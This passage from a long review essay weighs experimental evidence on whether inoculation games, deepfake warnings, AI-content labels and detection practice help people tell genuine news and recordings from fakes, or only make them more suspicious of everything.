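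Belief in true posts also fell, by about as much. One team found a slightly larger fall for false posts than for true ones, but the combined data showed no difference, and the area under the curve, which measures how well people tell true posts from false ones, didn't change. In a Bayesian test, the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this discrimination than if it had one. Three-quarters of the posts were false, which alone might have made people more suspicious, but the Tetris group saw the same mixture and became only slightly more suspicious.

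### The reply from inoculation researchers

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a much larger pool of data, 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants, and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. The team included van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, both prominent supporters of inoculation.

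Stafford considered this work to be of very high quality, noting that the team registered its plan in advance and published its data and code. The improvement appeared along the whole curve, so it didn't depend on where participants set their threshold. His remaining doubt was that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false items with clear but unrealistic signs of being false, the combined result would have it too. He moved partway back towards thinking that inoculation works, but did not consider the matter settled.

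*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* found the same result as the critics in a different pool of studies. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments through the control groups they share, and it covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to older people did not improve discrimination between true and false information, and all three made participants more likely to judge information false. Only paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without that side effect, which suggests that some errors come from lack of effort.

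### Why the pooled results disagree

All of Simchon and colleagues' experiments tested inoculation, but the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* shows that only 729 of the 19,260 people in that paper's main analysis received it, compared with 5,015 who received media literacy training. The extended analysis of all 30,530 people includes 2,711 who received inoculation and another 1,466 who received inoculation plus feedback. The paper's inoculation sample is therefore fairly small, although it is a large study of prebunking overall. Some of its other findings are based on even fewer people, such as the conclusion that feedback by itself had no significant effect, which comes from 57.

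Simchon and colleagues have much more data on inoculation, so their result should count for more than the similar totals imply. However, more experiments don't solve a problem with the test items. In the Bad News studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined, the researchers wrote the false posts to contain the techniques that the game teaches, and took the true posts from real news. A player who learned to recognise those techniques would get better at sorting these posts, but might not get better at judging real news, because false stories may lack the techniques and true ones may use them.

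Simchon and colleagues describe the improvement as better discrimination between "reliable and unreliable news", or between credible and manipulative content. This overlaps with telling true from false, but a manipulative post can be true, so a lesson could make people better at noticing manipulation without making them better at working out what happened. That would explain some of the disagreement even if both sides' calculations are correct, though nobody has yet shown that it is the main cause.

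The statistical methods also differ. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a score for each participant, analyzed each experiment separately, and then combined the results. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which analyzes all the experiments together and uses the larger ones to make the estimates from the smaller ones more stable. Such a model can detect a smaller improvement, especially with 33 experiments instead of a handful. This could explain the disagreement about discrimination, but it doesn't obviously explain why suspicion rose in one analysis and not in the other.

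The network meta-analysis discarded more information. It converted rating scales into categories, treated any midpoint answers as missing, and excluded the participants who gave them. In all, it lost 27.68% of its participants. Someone whose rating of a false post falls from 3 to 1 on a seven-point scale has become much surer that it is false, but a division into true and false records no change. Excluding people who chose the midpoint may also remove many who are unsure, the people a lesson might be expected to affect most.

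A team with no stake in the games could help by pooling the raw data again. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay registered a plan to do this in December 2024 (*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, 2024). By June 2025, they had processed 13 experiments on treatments such as warning labels and literacy tips (*Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, 2025). None of the experiments tested an inoculation game. Pfänder and Altay said it was "not (yet) clear" whether such treatments help people tell true from false information or only make them more sceptical. They do not appear to have published final results.

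So far, it seems that inoculation can teach people to notice certain techniques, but that the original games also made players more suspicious of true news whose accuracy was uncertain. Inoculation probably improves people's ability to tell true news from false, but only slightly when the true items are as hard to judge as the false ones. The student replications give reason to doubt even this small benefit for the original version of Bad News.

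### Feedback and reminders

Feedback exercises may make the games work better. In a series of experiments, researchers added them to Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square, and compared these versions with the same games without feedback. The exercises improved discernment, mainly because players got better at recognising real news, and a signal detection analysis confirmed the result. This is encouraging because the mistake suspicious players make is to doubt real news. It is also plausible, since players who learn only how misinformation works get no practice in recognising accurate news.

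In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent suspicion by including in their training a short reminder that persuasive language doesn't by itself make a claim false. They used a language model to identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims. Two researchers then consolidated these tactics into 48 strategies, which the team organised into 13 groups, including appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy theories. The team then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. People in the full version read about the strategies, practised identifying them on three claims with feedback, and received the reminder. Everyone rated seven true claims and 13 AI-written false ones.

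Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7. So the training didn't make people cynical, even in a group that learned the strategies without the reminder. It also didn't clearly make them more discerning. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full training than with none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

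Guo and colleagues found a gain of 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. They planned this comparison in advance, but the 95% range for the 0.42-point gain runs from 0.03 to 0.80, so the gain could be very small. If it holds up, it is useful, because people most need help with claims they know nothing about.

The reminder mattered more when Guo and colleagues gave the same material to language models asked to rate claims as if they were American adults. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got worse at separating true from false claims when it learned the strategies without the reminder, because it began to doubt the true ones. It improved when it also got the reminder. A language model's ratings are weak evidence about people, especially as the human participants didn't react this way, but the result shows how learning the strategies can lead to treating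 anything persuasive as false.

### Fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage

Stafford cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation increases suspicion without improving people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study is useful evidence about suspicion, but it didn't test inoculation games or videos. The researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong realistic social media posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false political claims.

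In the United States and Poland, most of these messages lowered belief in false claims, and many also lowered belief in true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but mostly too small to distinguish from chance. In the United States, the only messages that significantly widened the gap in rated accuracy between true and false claims were fact-checks that drew attention to whoever had made the false claim. These lowered the rated accuracy of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11, while ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered them by 0.14 and 0.13.

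The coverage result is probably the most relevant to synthetic media, because news stories about deepfakes reach many people who never take a course or play a game. If true items outnumber false ones by 19 to one, as in the simulation by Acerbi and colleagues, even the fact-checks would do more harm by reducing belief in true items than good by reducing belief in false ones.

This result should not be overstated, because trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions hardly changed, so people who rated a few true claims lower had not become distrustful in general. The effects also didn't last. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the good and bad effects had gone. A single message seems to change people's answers only briefly, and the study can't show what happens to someone who sees similar messages every week for years.

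### How long the effects last

Most inoculation experiments measure the effect immediately, including 35 of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. Experiments that Maertens and colleagues published in 2021 followed players of the game Bad News for longer. In one, players rated posts straight after the game and again one, five and 13 weeks later, and they still gave false posts lower ratings at the end. In another, players were tested after the game and not again until nine weeks later, when the effect was negligible. Maertens and colleagues concluded that the repeated tests had maintained the effect in the first group, much as booster doses do for a vaccine.

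Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis changes the meaning of this result. Among the 58 players who took the repeated tests, the average area under the curve was 0.88 both before and after the game, but suspicion rose from −0.16 to an average of 0.14 and stayed higher for the whole 13 weeks. The extra tests therefore preserved suspicion in this group. With so few players and only three true items, these data aren't enough to conclude that every booster works this way.

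In 2025 Maertens and colleagues published a larger set of experiments that compared written, video and game versions of inoculation. The written and video lessons could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of the games faded sooner. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened the effect again, which supports the view that it fades mainly because people forget. The network meta-analysis also found some delayed benefit from prebunking of all kinds, with better discrimination after three to four weeks, though participants had also become stricter.

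Forgetting is a weaker objection to the idea that public access protects people, because those who use generators or see synthetic clips every day are constantly reminded that fakes exist. But reminders only renew what people have already learned, which may be no more than suspicion.

### What carries over to synthetic media

The games teach people to notice persuasion techniques, but a deepfake need not use any of them. In a fabricated clip, a finance minister might calmly announce that a bank is in trouble, with no emotional language, conspiracy theory or attack on an opponent. A genuine recording of a massacre is frightening and may well set groups against each other. Someone who applied the lessons of Bad News to these two videos could accept the fake and doubt the real one. Guo and colleagues point out that in text, too, a technique shows how somebody communicates a claim, not whether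 the claim is true.

Some of the training could still help. Synthetic clips often come with a caption or post that may use the familiar techniques even if the clip doesn't. The lesson on impersonation in Bad News is the most relevant to deepfakes, since it may prompt people to ask who is behind a message. The gain that Guo and colleagues found on unfamiliar topics is also relevant, because a new clip usually shows something the viewer hasn't heard about. But they tested only text claims, so the gain may not be the same for video.

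What people learn seems quite narrow, even within text. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson on judging accuracy made participants slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. It didn't meaningfully change how they judged false statements that supported climate action, or true statements of either kind. A lesson about text that doesn't carry over from one side of the climate debate to the other seems unlikely to help people judge faces and voices.

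A lesson designed for synthetic media would have to teach different cues, such as mismatched lip movements or strange lighting. These flaws may disappear with the next version of a generator, and people who had learned to look for them would then take their absence as a sign that a clip is real. Lessons about rhetorical techniques stay current because techniques such as appeals to fear have worked for centuries and will go on working.

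Because suspicion doesn't depend on any particular cue, it can transfer from headlines to video more easily than skill at spotting fakes can, and it doesn't go out of date when the tools improve. A general warning that deepfakes exist gives people a reason to be suspicious but no cues to look for, so experiments with such warnings test more directly how publicity about these tools affects belief in authentic recordings.

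## Experiments on warnings, labels and lessons about deepfakes

A deepfake can leave people unsure what to believe even when it doesn't fool them. In a British experiment published in 2020, researchers showed 2,005 people all or part of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama, which the comedian Jordan Peele had made with BuzzFeed as a public warning. In it, Obama appears to insult Donald Trump in crude terms. Two groups saw clips of four or 26 seconds that left out the part explaining the deception. A third group saw the whole video, which shows Peele beside the fake Obama and reveals that he is supplying the voice.

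Participants then said whether Obama had ever used the insult about Trump. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, point out that only half could tell that he hadn't. Among the rest, twice as many were unsure as were deceived. The explanation reduced uncertainty but not outright deception. Between 15% and 17% of each group answered yes, while 27.5% of those who saw the whole video answered "I don't know", compared with 35% and 37% of those who saw the short versions.

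People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, and the researchers concluded that deepfakes lower trust by creating uncertainty. But the estimated effect on average trust was only about 0.015 points on a four-step scale, because unsure people's trust was 0.175 points lower and the short clips made only about one extra person in 12 unsure. The researchers couldn't assign people to be unsure, so some other difference between people might explain the lower trust. Nobody in the experiment watched an authentic video, so it didn't test whether learning about deepfakes makes people doubt genuine recordings.

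### A general warning

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested warnings about deepfakes in two online experiments in 2020. For the first, they hired an actor to play a fictional politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They showed 1,396 Americans either the genuine recording or a deepfake version of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip, so the researchers could measure the warning's effect separately for each version.

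The warning began, "Computer scientists are increasingly concerned about 'DeepFake' videos". It then explained that computers can now convincingly manipulate videos to make people appear to say things they never said. It didn't indicate whether the clip below it was fake or include advice on how to tell.

After watching, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the fake video, from −0.4 to 0.1, and by 0.73 points for the genuine one. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance, so the warning made people more suspicious of both versions without helping them tell the two apart.

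The second experiment used a genuine clip of a politician. In a 2002 debate Mitt Romney, a Republican, had promised to protect "a woman's right to choose", a position unusual enough for his party that viewers might suspect a fake. Ternovski and colleagues showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew which party he belonged to, half of them with the same warning. Of those who saw the warning, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. When asked later whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, people who had seen the warning were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer correctly that he had.

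By coincidence, 24.2% of unwarned viewers in the first experiment also called the fake video a deepfake, and the warning raised that share to 35.4%. The two experiments used different clips and viewers, so combining them illustrates the pattern but doesn't properly measure d′. If "deepfake" judgments of the fake politician count as hits and those of Romney as false alarms, d′ is 0.00 without the warning and 0.02 with it, while c falls from 0.70 to 0.39, almost exactly as the denial prediction describes.

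The evidence that suspicion rose is strong, but the evidence that warnings can't help viewers tell real videos from fake ones is weaker, because this fake gave them very little to notice. Face-swap software learned the actor's face from another recording of him and laid it over his own face in the essential-oils video, so the words, gestures and setting were identical in both versions. A warning might have helped more with a clumsier fake.

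Face swaps of this kind were typical of 2020. Fakes from today's generators are unlikely to be easier to spot. A warning may now have a smaller effect, however, because people already know about deepfakes. Only about 36% of the British participants in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues had heard of them beforehand. The position of the warning also matters. People who read it directly above a clip could reasonably take it as a hint about that clip, whereas most people hear about deepfakes from news stories, long before they encounter a doubtful recording. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that repeated news coverage might have a larger effect than their single warning.

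Lewis and colleagues tried a more specific warning. They showed people in Britain five videos of the actor Tom Cruise, one of them a high-quality deepfake, and told one group beforehand that at least one of the videos was fake. Only 21.6% of this group selected only the deepfake. Nearly half chose more than one video, so they suspected at least one genuine recording.

That result is close to the 20% expected if everyone had chosen one video at random, but only slightly more than half of the group chose a single video. About four in ten of those chose correctly, twice the rate expected by chance. So the warned viewers had some ability to spot the fake, but many also suspected genuine videos. It is unclear whether the warning gave them that ability, because Lewis and colleagues asked the unwarned groups a different question, whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. About a third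 said yes, both among those who had seen the deepfake (32.9%) and among those who had seen only genuine videos (34.1%).

### Lessons about deepfakes

A lesson can do more than a warning by showing people what to look for. *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* describes an experiment with 297 people, some of whom watched an inoculation video about deepfakes. Everyone then judged ten clips, some real and some fake. Those who had watched the video were more accurate by 0.625 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short lesson.

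Here the researchers also tested authentic clips, but the reported gain is in overall accuracy, which combines fakes caught with real clips accepted. Belief in the real clips could therefore have risen or fallen. Suspicion alone would be unlikely to produce so large a gain if half the clips were real, but it could explain much more of the gain if most were fake. The published 95% range, 0.61 to 1.32, is also inconsistent with the reported effect of 0.625, which should lie near the middle of the range. The range would normally be about 0.39 to 0.86 for two equal groups totalling 297 people. The lesson probably helped, and this is the best sign so far that people can learn to recognise deepfakes, but the result needs repeating with separate scores for real and fake clips.

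Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, compared passive inoculation, which people read, with active inoculation, in which they play a game. A third group received neither. Participants then saw a political deepfake that agreed or disagreed with their views. Inoculation made people more aware of deepfakes and more willing to look for further information, and it lowered the deepfake's credibility. But no group saw an authentic video, so it's unclear whether inoculation improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious.

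Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, did separate them. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. One watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, such as a false report that a court had convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art, such as a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everybody then saw four genuine news items and four AI-generated fakes, each a headline with an image, and said whether each event had happened.

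People in all three groups were poor at telling genuine news from fake. Average d′, a measure of this ability on which zero is chance, was 0.12 among people who had watched nothing and 0.14 among those who had watched the disinformation video, and a test across the three groups found no difference. The disinformation video raised the share of items people called false by roughly four percentage points, and this applied to genuine news as well as fake. Many of its viewers wrote that it had scared them and that they didn't know "what to believe anymore".

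The increase in suspicion is uncertain because it depended on how the data were analysed. Tulin and colleagues found it when they pooled all the answers in an ordinary logistic regression, which treats eight answers from one person as if they came from eight people and so makes chance differences look more reliable. When they calculated c for each person, it was −0.07 without a video and −0.22 with the disinformation video, but the differences among the three groups weren't statistically significant. The art video group fell between the other two and couldn't be distinguished from either.

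Tulin and colleagues also asked participants whether they already knew about generative AI. Those who did were less likely to call news false than those who didn't, which goes against the idea that familiarity makes people suspicious of everything. They weren't detectably better at telling genuine news from fake, however. Nobody assigned them their familiarity, so age, education or interest in technology could account for the difference. (The next section covers experiments in which people practise detection or use the tools themselves.)

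The content of the lessons may explain why the results differ. Tulin and colleagues deliberately gave no tips for recognising AI-generated material, so their video was a longer, more vivid general warning. The inoculation video analysed examples of deepfakes. Public access roughly amounts to a demonstration of what a generator can do, so it resembles Tulin and colleagues' video, which did not make viewers better at telling real from fake.

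### Being swayed by a video known to be fake

People can recognise a deepfake and still be influenced by it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used a deepfake in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admits in a bar that he took a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 people watched it after reading a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Another 100 watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Both groups then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant it was impossible to say.

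A confession known to be fake is no evidence of guilt, so both groups should have given ratings near 0. The control group averaged −0.40, but the warned group averaged 0.87. The 52 people in the warned group who said they thought the video was a deepfake also averaged 0.87. More than half of them said they thought Carter was guilty because of what the video showed.

The second experiment added the genuine recording of the confession, performed by an actor, and a general warning that deepfake videos exist. The table gives the average ratings of Carter's guilt.

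| Warning before the video | Genuine confession | Deepfake confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.62 |

Without a warning, people found the deepfake as convincing as the real confession. The general warning lowered belief in Carter's guilt after both videos, consistent with the findings of Ternovski and colleagues. It didn't detectably change how many people said the video was a deepfake, so a vague doubt was apparently enough to make the evidence less persuasive. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings.

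The general warning reduced perceived guilt by 1.41 points for the deepfake and 0.69 points for the genuine confession. The larger fall for the deepfake may mean that the warning helped some viewers notice its flaws, but each group had only about 40 people, and the analysis found no reliable difference in how the warnings affected the two videos. The fall for the genuine confession was statistically significant by itself, so there is stronger evidence that the warning made the genuine confession less convincing than that it helped viewers spot the fake.

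The results may also understate people's reasons for relying on a flagged video. Clark and Lewandowsky counted "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" as believing the warning, so some of those 52 people may only have leaned towards thinking the video was fake. The case was also fictional, and participants may have assumed that a bribe took place because the story was about one. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that how the task was framed could explain part of the effect. A third experiment, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, gave similar results for the flagged deepfake, but the specific warning had no clear effect on belief in the genuine version.

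Larger experiments have since confirmed that warnings only partly work. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. Viewers who were warned that the video was probably fake were less sure of his guilt than unwarned viewers, but surer than people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness was a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect.

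Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike leaving an event unexplained. The video named a culprit, the warning discredited that explanation without offering another, and some participants still believed the original one. If this is right, a denial would work better if it included an account of what really happened. The experiments included no authentic video, so they don't show whether the same warning would do more damage to a true accusation.

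A deepfake can also harm somebody's reputation without convincing anyone. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a genuine political address. Others watched a deepfake of either Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters or Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

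Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought worse of both politicians after watching the deepfakes. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician beforehand. Fact-checks that refuted the false statements point by point lowered belief in the videos further but did not repair the politicians' reputations. A warning with general tips on judging news had almost no effect. Most of the damage to the politicians' reputations faded by the end of the week without any intervention.

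These viewers could tell fake from real, partly because the speeches were so out of character and the imitation had visible and audible flaws. They would have scored well on d′ and been classed as well protected. The protection prediction therefore also requires people to disregard the fakes they recognise, which they often fail to do completely. The quick recovery suggests that a single deepfake does limited harm, though one released the day before an election could influence votes before its effect faded.

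### Labels on AI content

Platforms can label individual items made with AI, rather than warn people about deepfakes in general. The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, and China has also issued labelling rules. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain how platforms label such items in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Most rely on users to declare realistic synthetic media when they upload it, and automatically label anything made with the platform's own tools. Several, including Facebook and TikTok, also read provenance records that follow a shared standard called C2PA, but a user can remove such a record by taking a screenshot. Software that looks for traces of AI in the image itself doesn't need a record, but it makes mistakes, especially with unfamiliar generators.

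Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish labels that say how an item was made from labels that say it may mislead. They tested both types on 7,579 Americans, using AI-generated images that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. In their first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In their second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that said only that an image was AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share the post or otherwise engage with it.

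Every image in those experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as a success. But a post can illustrate a true story with a synthetic picture, so an AI label doesn't mean that the claim is false. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which some claims were true. Labels made people less likely to think the AI images were authentic, but also less likely to believe the accompanying posts, even true ones.

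Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the same problem by testing every combination of true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and Europe. Labeling the AI images made people slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated by AI (84.9% correct with labels, 82.1% without) but worse at accepting true claims illustrated by AI. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People treated the label as a sign that the particular claim was false, and didn't become readier to call claims false in general.

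Doubting claims because their images were labelled as AI-generated was bound to cause errors in the experiment, because half of the claims with AI images were true. On a real platform, the label might be a better guide if most realistic AI images accompanied false claims. But platforms rely heavily on users to declare AI-generated content, and people who want to deceive have a strong reason not to, so the labelled items may be mostly harmless.

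Labels on written material also affect how accurate people say it is more than they affect its influence. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an article on a representative sample of British adults and found that the label made it seem less accurate but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether readers believed an AI model or a human expert had written them, or knew nothing about the author. This is less worrying than people being swayed by a fake confession, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

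### What people infer from a missing label

If platforms label some synthetic items, people may assume that everything else is authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that after people saw labels on some of the AI images, they thought unlabelled content was more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated by ordinary, unlabelled photographs. Labels meant to stop deepfakes could therefore make an old photograph with a misleading caption more convincing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also note that an earlier experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines when others were labelled. The effect may be stronger for images than for text.

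Some of this extra trust is justified. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 clips were fake. If a platform correctly labels 30 of those, only 20 of the remaining 970 clips are fake, or about 2% instead of 5%, so viewers should trust an unlabelled clip slightly more. Since nearly all unlabelled clips are authentic, the extra trust mostly goes to genuine recordings, which would make it harder to falsely deny them.

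A person using an open-source program at home can leave out the provenance record, and somebody planning a serious deception is likely to do so. The 20 unlabelled fakes would then include the ones their makers most wanted people to believe, and viewers would be less suspicious of them than before. Höltervennhoff and colleagues partly tested this by giving one group faulty labels, which missed some AI images and marked some human-made ones. This group was worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw correct labels, because they kept relying on the labels.

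Wrong labels can also discredit authentic items. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, participants who were warned that the genuine confession was a deepfake gave Carter an average guilt rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 among those who saw no warning. A mistaken platform label could help a guilty person in the same way, without that person having to lie.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest marking authentic content as well, as YouTube does when a provenance record confirms that a video came from a camera. One reason to do this is that people also doubt real pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real news agency photograph or a matching AI image, and many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who thought so rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, and their interest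 in its newsletter was lower by a similar amount. The suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings, because people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its picture. Labelling the AI images did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the pictures came from.

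## Whether practice and hands-on use teach people to spot fakes

Without a warning or a label, viewers have to spot fakes by eye and ear. Public access to generative AI might make them better at this, because people now see more synthetic media and some make it themselves. Researchers have often tested whether seeing and judging more fakes helps, but have rarely studied people who make them.

### How well people do now

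Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025 (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Each person watched nine real clips and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The clips were silent, lasted a few seconds and showed ordinary scenes about health, the environment or entertainment.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covers crisis footage, where a mistake could matter more. Three reviewers judged each of 1,812 real and 16,038 generated videos, and could answer "uncertain".

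For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in everyday legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had a language model describe each photograph and gave the descriptions to six image generators. The combined set of 1,400 authentic and synthetic images is called SLED-1400. Each of 136 adults, recruited without regard to expertise, judged ten authentic and ten synthetic images.

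| Material | Authentic items judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday videos (Xue and colleagues) | 63.5% | 61.5% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Crisis videos (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*) | 71.9% | 60.3% | 1.06 | 0.17 |
| Legal evidence photographs (Tan and colleagues) | 64.2% | 65.4% | 0.76 | −0.02 |

(Xue and colleagues report their own d′ and c. The other values follow from the overall percentages, leaving out "uncertain" and "unsure" answers.)

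People did better than guessing in all three tests, but not by enough to be much use where fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, as in the earlier example. Viewers as accurate as those in Xue and colleagues' study would catch about 31 of the fakes but also call about 347 authentic clips fake, so more than nine in ten of the clips they called fake would be authentic.

These scores also depend on which items the researchers chose. Xue and colleagues discarded videos that looked artificial overall and used a pilot test to remove items that were too easy or too hard. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately picked difficult Midjourney pictures, and people were right 54% of the time. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2025) found an average accuracy of 60% among 87 people who judged 36 clips. According to Xue and colleagues,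 that average fell to 43% for clips generated from text alone.

In Tan and colleagues' study, people caught 93.0% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83.1% from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 52.5% from GPT-Image-1.5, 51.0% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The researchers kept the one image that each generator returned, whereas someone planning a fraud could make twenty and submit the best.

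Tan and colleagues are slightly too pessimistic in describing the last two figures as indistinguishable from chance, because the same people called only 35.8% of authentic photographs synthetic. Catching 48.5% of fakes at that false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.33, which is poor but better than guessing. For Qwen-Image-Plus, d′ would be about 1.84.

Suspicion also varied with the subject of the photograph. People rejected 51.3% of the real pictures of receipts but only 31.2% of the real pictures of damaged electronics. They mistook 29.1% of the fake receipt pictures and 43.1% of the fake electronics pictures for real ones. People seem to have set a different threshold for each type of picture, perhaps because they expect receipts to be easy to forge.

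Four AI models that judged the same images made the opposite mistake. They never rejected an authentic photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A verdict of "synthetic" from one of these models is therefore strong evidence that a picture is fake, but a verdict of "real" does almost nothing to rule out a good generator.

### What better generators have done to the scores

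Scores were much higher in some earlier tests. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, mostly using speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the first experiment, people who watched the videos with sound correctly identified 85% of the real speeches and 87% of the deepfakes, which used voice actors.

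The researchers then improved the deepfakes with 2023 software and made two versions of each, one with the actor's voice and one with a synthetic copy of the president's. People caught 83% of the deepfakes with the actor's voice and 72% of those with the synthetic voice, and accepted 86% of the real speeches. Changing only the voice reduced d′ from about 2.0 to 1.7. This is better evidence of the effect of improved tools than a comparison between studies, because the speeches and speakers stayed the same. However, the voice software dates from 2023, before ten-second cloning.

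Faces show a similar decline. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested viewers on faces from StyleGAN3, a program that generates portraits of people who don't exist. Ordinary viewers caught only about 31% of the synthetic faces. Their d′ was about −0.5, which means they called real faces fake more often than synthetic ones. Super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, had scored above chance on the program's previous version in another study, but they did no better than chance on StyleGAN3.

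Knowing what the person in the picture looks like may not help either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that viewers could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs. The researchers suspect that the most famous faces are the easiest to imitate, because the model was probably trained on more pictures of them. If so, familiarity helps viewers least with the public figures whom deepfakes are most likely to target.

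Older research suggests that deepfake video is no more deceptive than audio or text. In autumn 2020 Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans a news feed that in some cases contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the scandal deceived 42% of those who saw the deepfake video, 44% of those who heard the audio and 42% of those who read the text. The video made people think slightly worse of Warren than the other versions did, but the difference was not significant.

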